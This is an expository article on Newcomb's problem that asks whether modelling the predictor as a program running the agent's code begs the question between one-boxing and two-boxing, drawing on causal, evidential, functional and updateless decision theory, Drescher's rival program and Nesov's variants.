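# Whether modeling Newcomb's predictor as a program that runs the agent's code changes the problem

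## Newcomb's problem and its translation into a program

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. A predictor with an excellent record puts money in two boxes according to what it predicts a person will do, and the person then takes either one box or both. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Philosophers still disagree about the right choice.

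Some decision theorists now write the problem as a short computer program in which the predictor runs the agent's code. In that program, an agent that takes one box always gets $1,000,000, and an agent that takes both always gets $1,000. This seems to settle the problem in favor of taking one box, but defenders of taking both can reply that the rewriting has changed the problem or built the conclusion into the program.

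### The original problem

One box holds $1,000. The other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the second box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor puts the million in the second box if it predicts one-boxing and leaves that box empty if it predicts two-boxing.

Nozick restated the problem in a letter that Martin Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in Scientific American. The letter makes explicit that the predictor makes its prediction, then fills the second box or leaves it empty, before the person chooses. The person knows all this, and the predictor knows that the person knows. Nozick also closed a loophole by stipulating that the predictor leaves the second box empty if it expects the person to decide by some random event, such as a coin toss.

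Most later writers make the $1,000 box transparent. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's version and that the change does not affect the structure of the case.

Two further stipulations matter more: the predictor is almost certainly right, and nothing acts backward in time. Nozick gave no percentage for the predictor's accuracy. He wrote only that the person has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, which has already correctly predicted the person's choices in many other situations and many other people's choices in this one. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Nozick expressly declined to consider backward influence. The choice comes too late to put money in the box or take it out.

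Nozick's original problem has a reliable predictor, but he left its method open. He suggested that the reader might imagine the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to test a theory of terrestrial psychology, or as God.

### The case for one box and the case for two

The possible payoffs are as follows.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
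|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should judge an act by the outcomes one would expect on learning that one had done it. A person who learns that they have taken one box should expect to find the million, because the predictor has very probably foreseen the act. To put numbers on this, Schmidtz and Wright suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time. The expected payoffs are then:

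- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing would still have the higher expected value if the predictor were far less accurate. If its accuracy is *p*, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × (1 − *p*) + $1,000 × *p*. One-boxing is worth more whenever *p* is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American did this calculation and thought it settled the problem. According to Gardner's column, of the first 148 letters from people who tried to resolve the problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both.

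Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should judge an act by what it would cause. Taking one box does not cause the million to be there, since the predictor has finished its work. Let *q* be the person's probability that the box is full. Because neither act has any effect on the contents, the same *q* applies to both:

- One box: *q* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

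The expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever the value of *q*. For someone who thinks the box equally likely to be full or empty, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. For someone almost sure that it is empty, with *q* at 0.01, the expected payoffs are $10,000 and $11,000. The table shows the same result without probabilities, because the lower row is $1,000 higher than the upper row in each column. Decision theorists call such an option dominant.

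Dominance reasoning can lead to bad decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. A one-boxer can claim that two-boxers make the same mistake, since a full box is much more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

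Nozick had considered this objection and answered it with a case about inheritance. A person does not know which of two men is their father. One of the men died young of a genetic disease, and the gene that causes it also produces a scholarly temperament. The person would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but picks baseball because choosing the academic life would be evidence of having the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice is evidence about who the father is but cannot change it. He concluded that a probabilistic link between act and state is not enough to overturn dominance unless the act influences the state, as studying influences passing. He thought Newcomb's problem should be treated like the disease case, though less clearly. He added a caution, which applies to both camps, that an easy case does not settle a hard one that resembles it,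 because whatever makes the hard case harder may also be a reason to decide it differently.

Two-boxers agree that they will probably leave with $1,000, and hold that the set-up rewards irrational people. Some defend taking both boxes even if the predictor is infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Howard Sobel's argument that even someone certain to get the million by one-boxing would have done better by taking both. This is relevant to the program version, in which the prediction is never wrong.

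### Source code, calls and determinism

A computer program is a list of instructions, and the text of those instructions is its source code. Programmers usually divide a long program into smaller named programs called functions. A function does some work and then returns a value, which is its result. One function can call another by including its name in its code. The computer then pauses the first function, runs the second, and resumes the first with the returned value.

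Suppose a payroll program has one function that calculates the tax on a salary, and runs it twice, in January to print an estimate and in December to make the deduction. If neither the salary nor the code has changed, the two results match because both runs apply the same instructions to the same figures, not because the January run caused the December result.

The match depends on the function being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. A function that uses a random number, reads a clock, or counts how often it has run could return one value in January and another in December.

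### The program version

In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Vladimir Slepnev (2010) wrote Newcomb's problem as a few lines of code. The agent and the world that contains it are both deterministic functions. The function `agent()` returns a choice, and `world()` calls `agent()` and returns the payoff. A world program is a program that, like `world()`, computes the agent's payoff and contains the agent's program or an equivalent of it. The listing below follows his model but spells out each step.

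```
 1   def world():
 2       prediction = agent()
 3       if prediction == "one box":
 4           hidden = 1000000
 5       else:
 6           hidden = 0
 7       choice = agent()
 8       if choice == "one box":
 9           return hidden
10       else:
11           return hidden + 1000
```

In the listing, `=` stores a value under a name, and `==` tests whether two values are the same. Lines 2 to 6 play the predictor's part by running the agent and filling the hidden box according to the result. In lines 7 to 11, the agent chooses and collects its payoff. The listing leaves out the agent's code and works with any `agent()` that returns "one box" or "two boxes". The decision problem is to work out which a good agent would return.

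The first case is an agent that returns "one box". Line 2 runs the agent and stores "one box" as the prediction. The test on line 3 succeeds, so line 4 puts $1,000,000 in the hidden box, and the computer skips lines 5 and 6. Line 7 runs the agent again. The agent is deterministic and its input has not changed, so it returns "one box" again. The test on line 8 succeeds, and line 9 pays out the $1,000,000 in the hidden box.

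If an agent returns "two boxes", line 2 stores that as the prediction, the test on line 3 fails, and line 6 leaves the hidden box empty. The agent returns "two boxes" again on line 7, so the test on line 8 fails. Line 11 then adds the visible $1,000 to the hidden box's $0, for a payoff of $1,000.

No deterministic agent can reach the other two cells of the payoff table. To get $1,001,000, an agent would have to return "one box" on line 2 and "two boxes" on line 7, and to get nothing it would have to do the reverse. The predictor, which was 90% accurate in the earlier calculation, is now perfect, and its method is now specified.

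The program keeps other features of the original problem. Line 2 runs before line 7, so the box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, and nothing on line 7 changes the value of `hidden`. A causal decision theorist can still make the usual argument for two-boxing from the last four lines, because line 11 pays $1,000 more than line 9 whatever the value of `hidden`.

### The theories behind the code

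Most people who write Newcomb's problem this way favour one-boxing, though for a different reason from EDT's. They think the prediction depends on the choice in some sense that is stronger than correlation but is not causation.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, call two physical systems subjunctively dependent when both compute the same function. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be confident that the other shows it too, though neither machine affects the other and their designs may differ. The dependence does not require a shared history, since two civilisations at opposite ends of the universe could each have discovered arithmetic. It does not include coincidences. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink if the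 buyer in Paris had picked a green one. Yudkowsky and Soares treat ordinary causal dependence as a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose in the same paper, is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision function wherever that function is computed. An agent who follows CDT imagines changing only its act and whatever the act causes, while an agent who follows FDT imagines changing the output of its decision function and everything that subjunctively depends on that output. In Newcomb's problem this includes the prediction, so the FDT agent compares a world where it one-boxes and the box is very probably full with one where it two-boxes and the box is very probably empty, and it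 takes one box. In a case like Nozick's inherited disease, the same agent ignores the correlation because a gene does not compute anybody's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory general account of how to reason about a function returning a different output than it does. A function that returns "one box" on some input does so of logical necessity, so imagining it returning "two boxes" means imagining something impossible.

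In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) introduced updateless decision theory (UDT). He described an agent that has access to its own source code, S, and to an input made up of its memories and sensory data. Dai proposes that the agent consider what would follow if S returned one output rather than another. Every program that calls S with that input would receive the chosen output, which would affect how the program runs from then on. The choice would also affect programs that call other code logically equivalent to S. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S, and has the agent choose the output with the best expected results across all the programs it cares about.

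UDT is called updateless because the agent does not begin by discarding the possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Dai illustrates this with the counterfactual mugging problem, also written as code. A coin lands heads and the agent is asked for $100. If it had landed tails, the agent would have received $10,000, but only if a predictor expected the agent to pay on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, it can only lose money by paying. But the output "give $100" also affects the tails branch, and if the predictor is accurate, a policy of paying earns $4,950 more on average than a policy of refusing. The predictor is a separate function whose workings Dai does not show, and the agent has to estimate its accuracy. Slepnev, who credits Dai's UDT among his sources, removes the need for this estimate by having the program call the agent directly.

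Code appeals to these writers partly because it puts the agent inside the world it tries to affect. Slepnev wanted a single `agent()` that would get the highest payoff it could from many different world programs, without knowing which one it would meet. He let the agent read the source code of both the agent and the world program, which removes all uncertainty about the set-up and leaves the more precise question of what it means to say that a deterministic program could have returned something else. Dai asks readers to put themselves in the place of an AI's decision algorithm, since it is normal for a program to have a copy running somewhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise describe decision theories as procedures that a person could follow step by step or a programmer could build into a machine.

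Their own version of Newcomb's problem is less specific than the listing. Its predictor is right 99% of the time, and its model of the agent might be a simulation, a mental picture or notes on scratch paper. Running the agent's exact code is the limiting case, where the model is perfect and the agent is deterministic. Neal's view is even further from the listing, since he takes it as uncontroversial that the participants in the standard problem are human beings, not programs.

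The translation raises three questions. Does writing the prediction as a call to the function whose output is in dispute assume the answer? Is the problem still the one Nozick published if the predictor is infallible and its method is known? And what does the code leave out, given that it doesn't specify which events cause which or what the agent knows about itself when it decides?

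## The charge that the code assumes the answer

An argument begs the question when it relies on a premise that nobody would accept without already accepting the conclusion. An example is the argument that a witness is honest because she says she is, since her word is no evidence unless she is honest.

Anyone who poses a thought experiment may stipulate its facts, and a reader who rejects them is discussing another case. Nozick stipulated that the predictor is almost certainly right and that nothing acts backward in time. One-boxers and two-boxers accept both stipulations and still disagree, so neither stipulation favors a side. If he had added that taking both boxes would make the second box empty and taking only the second would make it full, causal decision theorists would take one box too, and the stipulation would have settled the dispute.

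The charge against the program version is that it makes an addition of this kind without announcing it. The argument has three steps:

1. CDT and its rivals disagree about what would follow if the agent chose otherwise.
2. Using one function for both the prediction and the act makes the two change together.
3. So the code settles the disputed point before anyone applies a decision theory to it.

### The three steps

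If an agent will in fact take one box and the predictor has foreseen this, everyone agrees that the agent will get $1,000,000. They disagree about what it would have got by taking both boxes. A causal decision theorist answers $1,001,000, because the box was already full. A defender of FDT or UDT answers $1,000, because the prediction would have been different too. Gary Drescher described the dispute in these terms in August 2009. One side infers that if the agent took both boxes, the predictor's simulation of it would probably do the same, even if in fact neither does. The other infers that the simulation might then not match the agent, even though in fact it does.

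The second step concerns the listing, where both line 2, which makes the prediction, and line 7, which makes the choice, call `agent()`. To compare the options, a reader imagines the function returning one answer, traces the program to the end, and then does the same with the other answer. Since the same function name appears on both lines, each change alters both the prediction and the choice. This way of comparing options is Dai's rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) gave timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT, a similar rule that covers every copy and simulation of the agent's computation.

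After that, the reader only has to compare $1,000,000 with $1,000, and $1,001,000 is never one of the outcomes. No way of filling in `agent()` makes it true that any given one-boxer would have left with $1,000 more by taking both boxes, as two-boxers hold.

The third step depends on both the listing and a rule for reading it, because the listing doesn't require a reader to imagine the function changing on both lines. A reader could instead let line 2 run as it is and overwrite the value of `choice` on line 7, which is closer to how CDT treats an act. For a one-boxing agent, overwriting `choice` with two-boxing would then pay $1,001,000. The charge is therefore best understood as applying to the code together with the rule that a choice changes the function's output wherever it occurs.

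### Drescher's rival program

Drescher is a one-boxer. In his book *Good and Real*, he argues for leaving the visible $1,000 even when the agent can see that the large box is empty. But in 2009 he questioned TDT's reasoning, wondering whether it was "effectively postulating the favored answer" by altering every instance of a computation whenever it altered one. He compared this to a proposal he had already criticized, made by the philosopher John Leslie in 1991, that people should choose as though they were also choosing for others of similar causal structure.

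His fuller statement came in February 2010, in the discussion under Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). The post presents a case in which TDT's definition of dependence gives the wrong result. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor works out whether the agent would take one box on seeing the million, and whether a very distant digit of pi, which the agent can't calculate, is zero. It puts in the million if exactly one of these is true. An agent that sees the million and takes both boxes can therefore infer that the digit is zero. Under Yudkowsky's definition at the time, this inference was enough to make the digit depend on the choice, so an agent that badly wanted the digit to be zero would take both boxes to make it zero.

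Drescher thought this decision was clearly wrong. Over many trials with different digits, about 10% of the digits would be zero whatever the agents did. But about 90% of the one-boxers would get the million, compared with 10% of the two-boxers.

Dai replied with a world program for the same puzzle, in which a digit of zero is worth a billion dollars to the agent. This bonus adds an average of $100 million to either policy, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Without it, an agent that would take one box on seeing the million averages $900,100, and an agent that would take both averages $101,000. Dai's method therefore recommends one-boxing in a puzzle where TDT's definition had failed.

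Drescher called this elegant, but thought the difficulty lay in the rules for setting up the world program. He was happy to stipulate the physical causes and effects, which tend to be uncontroversial. But he asked what justified using the same S, Dai's name for the agent's code, in more than one place. A rule for doing so might give wrong answers, as TDT's had, or it might beg the question by presupposing which things depend on the agent's decision, when the theory is supposed to determine that.

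To show that there was a choice to make, he wrote a rival program. Its predictor examines a separate constant program, S1, which in fact gives the same answer as the agent. His version kept the transparent boxes and the digit of pi. With the opaque box of the original problem, the same idea changes one line of the earlier listing:

```
 2       prediction = model()
```

The other ten lines stay the same. The function `model()` is a fixed piece of code that returns whatever `agent()` actually returns. It could even be a word-for-word copy of the agent's code under another name.

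Suppose the agent in fact takes one box. Both programs then pay $1,000,000, because lines 2 and 7 of the program version both produce "one box", and `model()` and `agent()` in the rival program both return "one box". Now suppose only the output of `agent()` changes, to "two boxes". In the program version, line 2 also produces "two boxes", so the hidden box is empty and the payoff is $1,000. In the rival program, line 2 still runs `model()`, which still returns "one box", so the hidden box contains $1,000,000 and line 11 pays $1,001,000.

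An agent that takes both boxes gets $1,000 from either program. If its output were "one box" instead, the program that runs the agent's code would pay $1,000,000. The rival program would pay nothing, because `model()` would still return "two boxes" and the hidden box would be empty.

| | Program version | Rival program |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in fact takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The same agent, had it taken both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
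| Agent in fact takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The same agent, had it taken one | $1,000,000 | $0 |

One-boxing earns either agent $999,000 more than two-boxing in the program version, but $1,000 less in the rival program. The rival program's result matches the causal decision theorist's view of Newcomb's problem.

The programs have to agree about what actually happens. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) explains the general principle, which statisticians call consistency. If someone sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway, every other variable also keeps its value. Sjölander finds the same idea in a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early causal decision theorists. They held that if I actually do something, then of all the worlds in which I do it, the one most like the actual world is the actual world itself. Two accounts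 of what would have happened can therefore differ only about the option the agent does not take. A record of actual runs, however long, covers only the options that agents took, so it can't show which program is right.

Defenders of EDT do not have to choose between the programs. Sjölander defines EDT's expected payoff for an act as the average among agents who actually perform it. If each agent's `model()` matches that agent, the average is $1,000,000 for one-boxers and $1,000 for two-boxers in both programs. The charge is therefore a problem for people who recommend one-boxing because of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, as defenders of FDT and UDT do.

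An agent that has not yet decided doesn't know which prediction `model()` returns, so Drescher gave his rival program a companion with a second constant, S2, that leads to the opposite prediction. If the agent holds both predictions fixed while it compares its own outputs, it repeats CDT's calculation from the original problem, which favors two-boxing by $1,000 however likely the agent thinks each program is. The agent still does what Dai asks, which is to choose the output with the best expected results across the programs it cares about, so whoever wrote the programs had already determined the result.

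### Is the program part of the problem?

Another participant in the 2010 discussion replied that the world program is part of the problem's description, not its analysis. On this view, Dai had only translated the problem faithfully into code, including its strange properties, and it is as tricky in code as in English. Yudkowsky had similarly written in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that the story of a philosophical dilemma implicitly gives its causal structure.

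This would answer the charge if the English description determined which program to write. But in both programs, the predictor acts first, predicts the choice correctly, and receives no influence from the future, as the description requires. Drescher likewise responded that several programs can faithfully match one description and still lead to different decisions.

The reply works better for a problem posed in code from the start, as Slepnev's was. There the code defines the problem, so it can't be a mistranslation. But a two-boxer can then accept one-boxing as the answer to Slepnev's problem without changing their mind about Nozick's.

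In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), a reply to Drescher's first version of the objection, Yudkowsky suggested making the agent a computer program and giving the predictor a copy of its source code and more computing power. He thought this would make the logical interpretation "very clear". However, these details fit the rival program just as well, since `model()` can be an exact copy of the agent's code. The rival program may even be closer to the physical arrangement, because a predictor that scans an agent and builds a copy has made a second object, which doesn't change when the original is later altered.

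### Is the problem underspecified?

The same participant suggested checking whether different translations of a problem into code are mathematically equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every combination of inputs. If they aren't, the problem is underspecified. If they are, a decision theory that gave different answers to them would have a serious problem.

Whether Drescher's two programs pass this test depends on what counts as an input. If the agent's function is an input, then feeding in first a one-boxer and then a two-boxer, while leaving `model()` alone, produces different payoffs in the two programs. They are therefore not equivalent, and by this test the problem is underspecified. If the agent's function is instead a fixed part of the program, as it is in Slepnev's code, then neither program has any inputs and both return the same number. The programs are now equivalent,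 and a theory that recommends one box for the first and two for the second has the serious problem that the participant described. His remedy was to treat the world program as an opaque object and not divide it into parts. But an agent that knew only the program's actual payoff would have nothing to compare it with.

Some versions of Newcomb's problem are underspecified. Neal discusses one that the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975, in which a predictor could be right about almost everyone but bad at recognizing one-boxers. If 990 of 1,000 people take both boxes, a predictor that always predicts two-boxing is right 99% of the time and wrong about every one-boxer. Neal rules this out by requiring the predictor to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers.

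Two participants in the 2010 discussion found another such gap when they translated a different puzzle into programs. In the puzzle, the agent has to pick red or green after hearing that a simulation of it with the same information picked the wrong color and got shot. Their programs differed because they assumed different procedures for the predictor. In one, the predictor delivers the message only if the simulation fails. In the other, it simulates the agent and then declares whichever color the simulation picked to be the wrong one. Once they compared assumptions, they understood each other's programs and agreed that the agent dies whichever color it picks. Dai advised translating a problem directly into a program without trying to simplify it.

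In both of these examples, a further fact about the set-up fills the gap, but it is hard to find one that would do the same for Drescher's programs. The programs match in the order of events, the prediction, the choice and the payoff. The only thing left to add is what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise, and the two camps disagree about that.

Drescher gave much the same response. He wrote that the two programs have the same causal structure and the same actual output, and differ only in what the payoff would have been. Since working out such consequences is the main purpose of a decision theory, he concluded that the solution was underspecified, not the problem. He wanted a theory that derives, from the physical structure of a situation, what would follow from each possible decision.

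Some academics also argue that the problem is underspecified. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, use Bayes nets, diagrams that show how the probability of each variable depends on others. They argue that the case for one box and the case for two assume different nets relating the choice to the prediction, and they prove that the two nets are incompatible. In their view, the paradox arises only when people are careless about which net they mean. An earlier version, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), adds that the prediction's accuracy does not affect this diagnosis.

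Neal disagrees. He thinks one of the two readings makes the prediction and the choice statistically independent, which removes the predictor's skill, the defining feature of the problem. A two-boxer doesn't need that reading, because the prediction can be good evidence of the choice without being an effect of it, and CDT is designed to exclude such evidence when comparing acts. Neal's objection doesn't apply to Drescher's rival program, where the prediction always matches the agent's actual choice, so someone can keep the predictor's perfect record and still recommend two-boxing.

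### Does the rival program describe a different predictor?

The participant who proposed the equivalence test later decided that the rival program was not Newcomb's problem. He argued that if the agent's code has to match S1, the world program already contains the agent's answer and the agent has no decision to make, and that if the agent's code can differ from S1, the predictor is simulating someone else. He traced the confusion to Dai's notation and said Dai should have made the agent's code an input to the world program, since that is what the player controls.

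The complaint that there is no decision to make applies equally to the program version, where `agent()` is deterministic and its code already settles what it will return. If that rules out a decision in one program, it does so in both. Making the agent's code an input does not help either. The programmer still has to decide whether the predictor runs that input or separate code, which is what Drescher was asking about.

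The complaint about simulating someone else is stronger. A `model()` that always returned "one box" would be wrong about every two-boxer. Nozick's predictor has a record of being right about many different people, so its predictions must vary with the person it examines. The program version represents this well, because line 2 runs whichever agent is present.

Two-boxers can accept all of this. If a different person had walked in, the predictor would have examined that person and might have made a different prediction. But two-boxers deny that the prediction would have been different if the same person had walked in, gone through the same examination, and then chosen differently. Substituting another agent into the listing shows what another person would get, and treating that result as what this person would have got means taking the one-boxer's side in the dispute.

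Drescher thought that his rival program needed one correction. The agent should know that its answer and S1's are the same, because the problem's description includes this fact. He proposed giving this fact to both the agent and the predictor as an extra input. A causal decision theorist can accept this too, because the agent can know that the two answers match and still believe that they would not have matched if it had chosen otherwise.

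### Is the agent's program a constant?

Dai answered that S is a constant, a particular piece of code that implements UDT. When he wrote as though it could vary, he was informally describing what happens inside the agent's computation. He added that a real AI would care about all possible world programs and would use its memories and sensory data to work out which of them call it. In a puzzle like Newcomb's, readers are to assume that the predictor has given the agent enough evidence to trust the predictor's account of the situation.

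That evidence can cover how the predictor works and how often it has been right, which is the same in both of Drescher's programs. The point about constants is right, though, and it corrects the second step of the charge. Nothing in the listing varies, so the prediction and the choice do not literally vary together. The variation comes in when the agent compares the output it will return with one it won't, which requires it to suppose that a constant has a different value.

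Dai's rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory* also covers code that is logically equivalent to S, so it can be applied to the rival program. If the agent can work out that `model()` is equivalent to its own code, it will suppose that the prediction changes with its choice, and it will take one box there too. Drescher got two-boxing only by holding S1 fixed.

Dai's rule gives the same answer whether the code uses one name or two for the equivalent programs, as long as the agent recognizes the equivalence, so his answer does not come just from the notation. But the charge can still be made against the rule, which was Drescher's original target in 2009. A causal decision theorist can accept that two programs are equivalent and still ask why their outputs would have matched if one of them had returned something else.

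Drescher also thought "equivalent" could be understood in many ways. Two programs might agree on the input they actually receive but differ on others, and they might run on different hardware or use different algorithms. He thought using the same S twice was perhaps straightforward if literally the same physical state implements it in both places, but that the objection mattered more once the predictor's code was only approximately similar to the agent's. A predictor that is right 90% of the time may well run such code.

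### Looking for an independent reason

Drescher thought Dai's program was correct and his own rival program incorrect, but said that "it remains to explain why". He added that his grasp of the theories was tentative and he might have misunderstood them.

The obvious reason is that one-boxers get rich. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky recommends starting from there. He argues that nobody can observe what would have happened, so we are free to construe it in whatever way produces a winning decision theory. On his view, we should first look at which agents get the money and then work out how to do the same. Two-boxers grant that one-boxers leave richer, but deny that any given one-boxer would have been poorer after taking both boxes, or that someone already facing a filled box can gain by changing how they decide. Sjölander has a related complaint about the whole field,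 that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well.

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky finds a similar difficulty in Drescher's own alternative, metacircular decision theory. An agent that follows it decides which facts to take into account by asking which selection would lead to the best outcome, but Yudkowsky objects that answering this requires a prior theory of what leads to what. He imagines an agent that starts with CDT at 7 a.m. and asks whether to adopt TDT. It would adopt TDT where its code has a physical effect after 7 a.m., because a later predictor would examine the new code. It would keep CDT for predictions made before 7 a.m., because changing its code now can't affect them. By its own standards, this agent has no reason to change further. The result of testing which theory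 does best can therefore depend on which theory the tester starts with.

If a causal decision theorist presented the rival program as the neutral translation of Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer could accuse them of assuming the opposite answer. Yudkowsky complains that CDT takes its whole account of what would have happened as "mana from heaven". The charge therefore shows that tracing the usual code is not enough to refute two-boxing, but it doesn't support two-boxing either.

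Drescher held UDT to the same standard in a later exchange. He had devised a puzzle called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which an agent with more computing power can do worse than one with less. By UDT's definition, the predictor in that puzzle does not depend on the agent's decision. Drescher agreed that this might be the right sense of dependence to use, but he did not accept UDT's own definition as a reason to think so.

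Yudkowsky's main reply to the 2009 objection was that an agent can infer the dependence from its own uncertainty about what a known computation will return, so nobody has to assume it. If he is right, a programmer who writes `agent()` on both lines is recording the result of an inference that a two-boxer could check.

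## Deriving the dependence from the code

Yudkowsky's point about inference suggests a stronger reply to the charge. A programmer could give the agent the source code of the whole program, without stating what depends on the agent's choice, and let it work out what follows from each output. If the agent then concludes that the prediction will match its choice, nobody has assumed this for it. Vladimir Nesov makes this reply in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). Slepnev had built on Nesov's ideas, and both drew on Dai.

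### Computational and logical consequences

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai divides the consequences of choosing an output into two kinds. One kind, computational consequences, consists of effects on programs that call the agent's code, S. In the program version of Newcomb's problem, the contents of the hidden box are a computational consequence of the choice because line 2 calls `agent()`.

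Logical consequences are a wider class that includes effects on programs that never call S but call code whose output is logically related to S's. That code can be equivalent to S, return only the first bit of S's output, or match S on some inputs but not others. In Drescher's rival program, the prediction is a logical consequence of the choice if `model()` is equivalent to the agent's code, but it is not a computational consequence.

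Tracing calls is mechanical, but recognizing a logical relation between programs can require difficult mathematics. An agent can read two programs in full without knowing that they always agree. Dai therefore gave his agent a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that, for each possible output, assigns probabilities to the ways the relevant programs might run. Dai did not specify how the subroutine works, and he called reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

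The subroutine therefore hides the step that Drescher questioned. An agent will take one box if its mathematical intuition links the prediction to the choice, and both boxes if its intuition holds the prediction fixed. Dai's description does not show which intuition is correct.

FDT has the same gap. Yudkowsky and Soares require someone to supply the logical dependencies, just as CDT needs someone to supply the causal structure. In their view, how to infer such dependencies from evidence may be the biggest question about FDT that nobody has yet answered. Neal thinks they assume that the predictor's model in Newcomb's problem contains the agent's own decision function, and he suggests that FDT might recommend two-boxing if the predictor instead sorted people into categories. Nesov and Slepnev have a better answer to this objection, because their agents look for the dependence in the code and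 accept it only if they can prove it.

### Three ways to write the program

Nesov wrote three variants of Slepnev's model of Newcomb's problem. The listings below are based on these variants, where 1 means taking one box and 2 means taking both. The expression `1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0` equals 1,000,000 if `agent()` returns 1, and 0 otherwise.

The first variant is a shorter form of the program version, and calls the same program twice:

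```
 1   def world_shared():
 2       hidden = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
 3       visible = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
 4       return hidden + visible
```

Nesov argues that `agent()` is only a name for a piece of code, so the two places where it occurs are not an input that the agent can set. A programmer could paste the code itself into lines 2 and 3, and then nothing in the program would stand out as the choice.

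In the second variant, as in Drescher's rival program, the predictor runs a different program that gives the same output:

```
 1   def world_separate():
 2       hidden = 1000000 if model() == 1 else 0
 3       visible = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
 4       return hidden + visible
```

Someone who searches this listing for the name `agent()`, or for code that matches the agent's, may find the agent only on line 3. They would conclude that the agent controls its act but not the prediction. Nesov thinks this conclusion is wrong, because the agent knows that the two programs give the same output.

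The third variant takes the act as an input:

```
 1   def world_input(act):
 2       hidden = 1000000 if model() == 1 else 0
 3       visible = 1000 if act == 2 else 0
 4       return hidden + visible
```

To play the game, the computer runs `world_input(agent())`. Nesov considers this the same problem as `world_separate()`, but he thinks the input leads readers to give the act on line 3 more weight than the prediction on line 2. He suggests substituting `agent()` for `act`, ignoring where the two programs were joined, and working out every dependence from scratch.

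The shared name in `world_shared()` misleadingly suggests that the prediction must change with the choice, while the input in `world_input(act)` misleadingly suggests that it must stay fixed. Nesov concludes that a stated dependence gets in the way of solving the problem correctly, even when it is part of the problem statement. This is a partial concession to Drescher, because it means that tracing two calls to `agent()` is not an argument for one-boxing. But giving the predictor's program a separate name is not an argument for two-boxing either.

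### Controlling a program with no inputs

Once the agent's code is in place, none of these programs has an input. Nesov calls such a program constant because its code completely determines its output. The payoff is then as fixed as the sum of 6288 and 1048, so it is hard to see how an agent could control it.

Nesov's answer depends on what the agent knows. The code determines the payoff, but the agent may be unable to work it out. The agent knows some logical facts and can derive others. It usually can't derive statements about its own decision, such as `agent() == 1`, but it can make such a statement true by deciding accordingly. Its decision also settles whatever follows from that statement, including the payoff. Nesov calls this ambient control because the agent affects the program wherever its decision has logical consequences, rather than from one particular location.

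The agent's code does not have to appear in the program. In reply to a commenter, Nesov notes that two programs with other names could produce the act and the prediction. If the agent can prove that both programs are equivalent to its own, it can reason exactly as before.

This is weaker than what "control" usually means. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* observes that an agent which proves that returning 1 implies a payoff of $1,000,000, and then returns 1, has in effect established that the payoff was $1,000,000 all along. A causal decision theorist can agree that the decision settles the payoff in this sense and still deny that it affects what is in the box.

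### How the proof-searching agent decides

Slepnev's agent replaces Dai's mathematical intuition with formal proof. It searches for proofs, up to a fixed maximum length, of statements of the form "`agent()` returns A implies `world()` returns U". When the search ends, it returns the act A from the proved statement with the largest payoff U.

With `world_shared()`, the agent can prove what follows from returning 1 in a few steps:

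1. Suppose `agent()` returns 1.
2. The test on line 2 succeeds, so `hidden` is 1,000,000.
3. The test on line 3 fails, so `visible` is 0.
4. Line 4 returns 1,000,000.
5. Therefore, if `agent()` returns 1, the payoff is $1,000,000.

If `agent()` returns 2, the test on line 2 fails and the test on line 3 succeeds. Line 4 then adds 0 and 1,000, so the agent proves that if `agent()` returns 2, the payoff is $1,000. It compares the two payoffs and returns 1. Neither proof requires the agent to examine its own code.

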